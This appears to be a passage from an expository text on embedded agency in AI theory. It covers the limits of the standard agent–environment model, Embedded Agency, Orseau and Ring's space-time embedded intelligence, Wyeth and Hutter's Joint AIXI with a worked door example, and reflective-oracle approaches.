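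Suppose that a failed push shakes the two-mode agent so hard that it switches straight back to push mode, pushes again and jams the door. Its agent function maps that history to waiting, so the model predicts a run that does not occur. The modeller could change the agent function to match, but at a door with a softer latch the same machine would not be shaken and would wait after the same history. It would then need a different agent function for each door. The modeller could instead make the memory part of the environment, but the part of the agent that reads the memory and chooses the action would remain outside the environment, and the model would still treat that part as indestructible.

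"The agent's next action" also becomes ambiguous if somebody copies the agent's program and memory onto a second machine halfway through a run, because two agents now share the same past. A model with several agents does not solve this, because it fixes their number from the start. The model can represent the time a decision takes by letting the agent wait, as Russell and Subramanian do, but it leaves out the other physical effects of thinking. Suppose two programs have the same agent function, but only one does a hard calculation that heats the processor enough to loosen a latch in the environment. The two programs will then have different runs.

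Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats several omissions of the standard model as aspects of one problem, which is that an agent is part of its environment. Such an agent is smaller than the environment, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It also has no clear boundary across which it acts, and it is made of parts that it or others may alter. The paper describes the resulting problems in detail but does not offer a complete theory to replace the standard model.

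Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012 with their work on space-time embedded intelligence. In their most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the whole environment. The environment can then read, copy, change or erase the agent like any other part of the tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to cover every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model that assumes so little is a useful theory of intelligence.

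Their proposal, "Joint AIXI", changes AIXI as little as possible. It predicts its actions and percepts together, as one sequence, so its own choices no longer cancel from the calculation and can become evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In one, the door is easy and the designer has built an agent that pushes first with probability 0.9. In the other, the door is hard and the agent pushes first with probability 0.3. An agent that considers pushing should raise the probability of an easy door from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

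Joint prediction makes learning less reliable. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's last action as the reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict these rewards reliably. But no program can generate such a sequence, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. A modified version, whose probabilities always add up to 1, learns to predict any deterministic environment, whichever actions the agent takes.

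*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes agents that predict actions and percepts together. These agents hold beliefs about universes, which contain both the agent and its environment. As in AIXI, shorter programs receive more weight, and a universe with two similar agents can be described by a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents. The agent therefore starts out expecting some similarity between itself and others. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth even while other agents are learning about it. When several such agents interact, each agent's behavior comes close to the best response to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it.

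It is hard to guarantee that the true universe is among the hypotheses, because a universe that contains the agent must also contain the agent's own reasoning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this with reflective oracles, as Kim and Lee do for AIQI. An algorithm that improves the longer it runs can approximate an earlier version of AIXI with reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they think it has a serious limitation. It still assumes unlimited computation, which leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.
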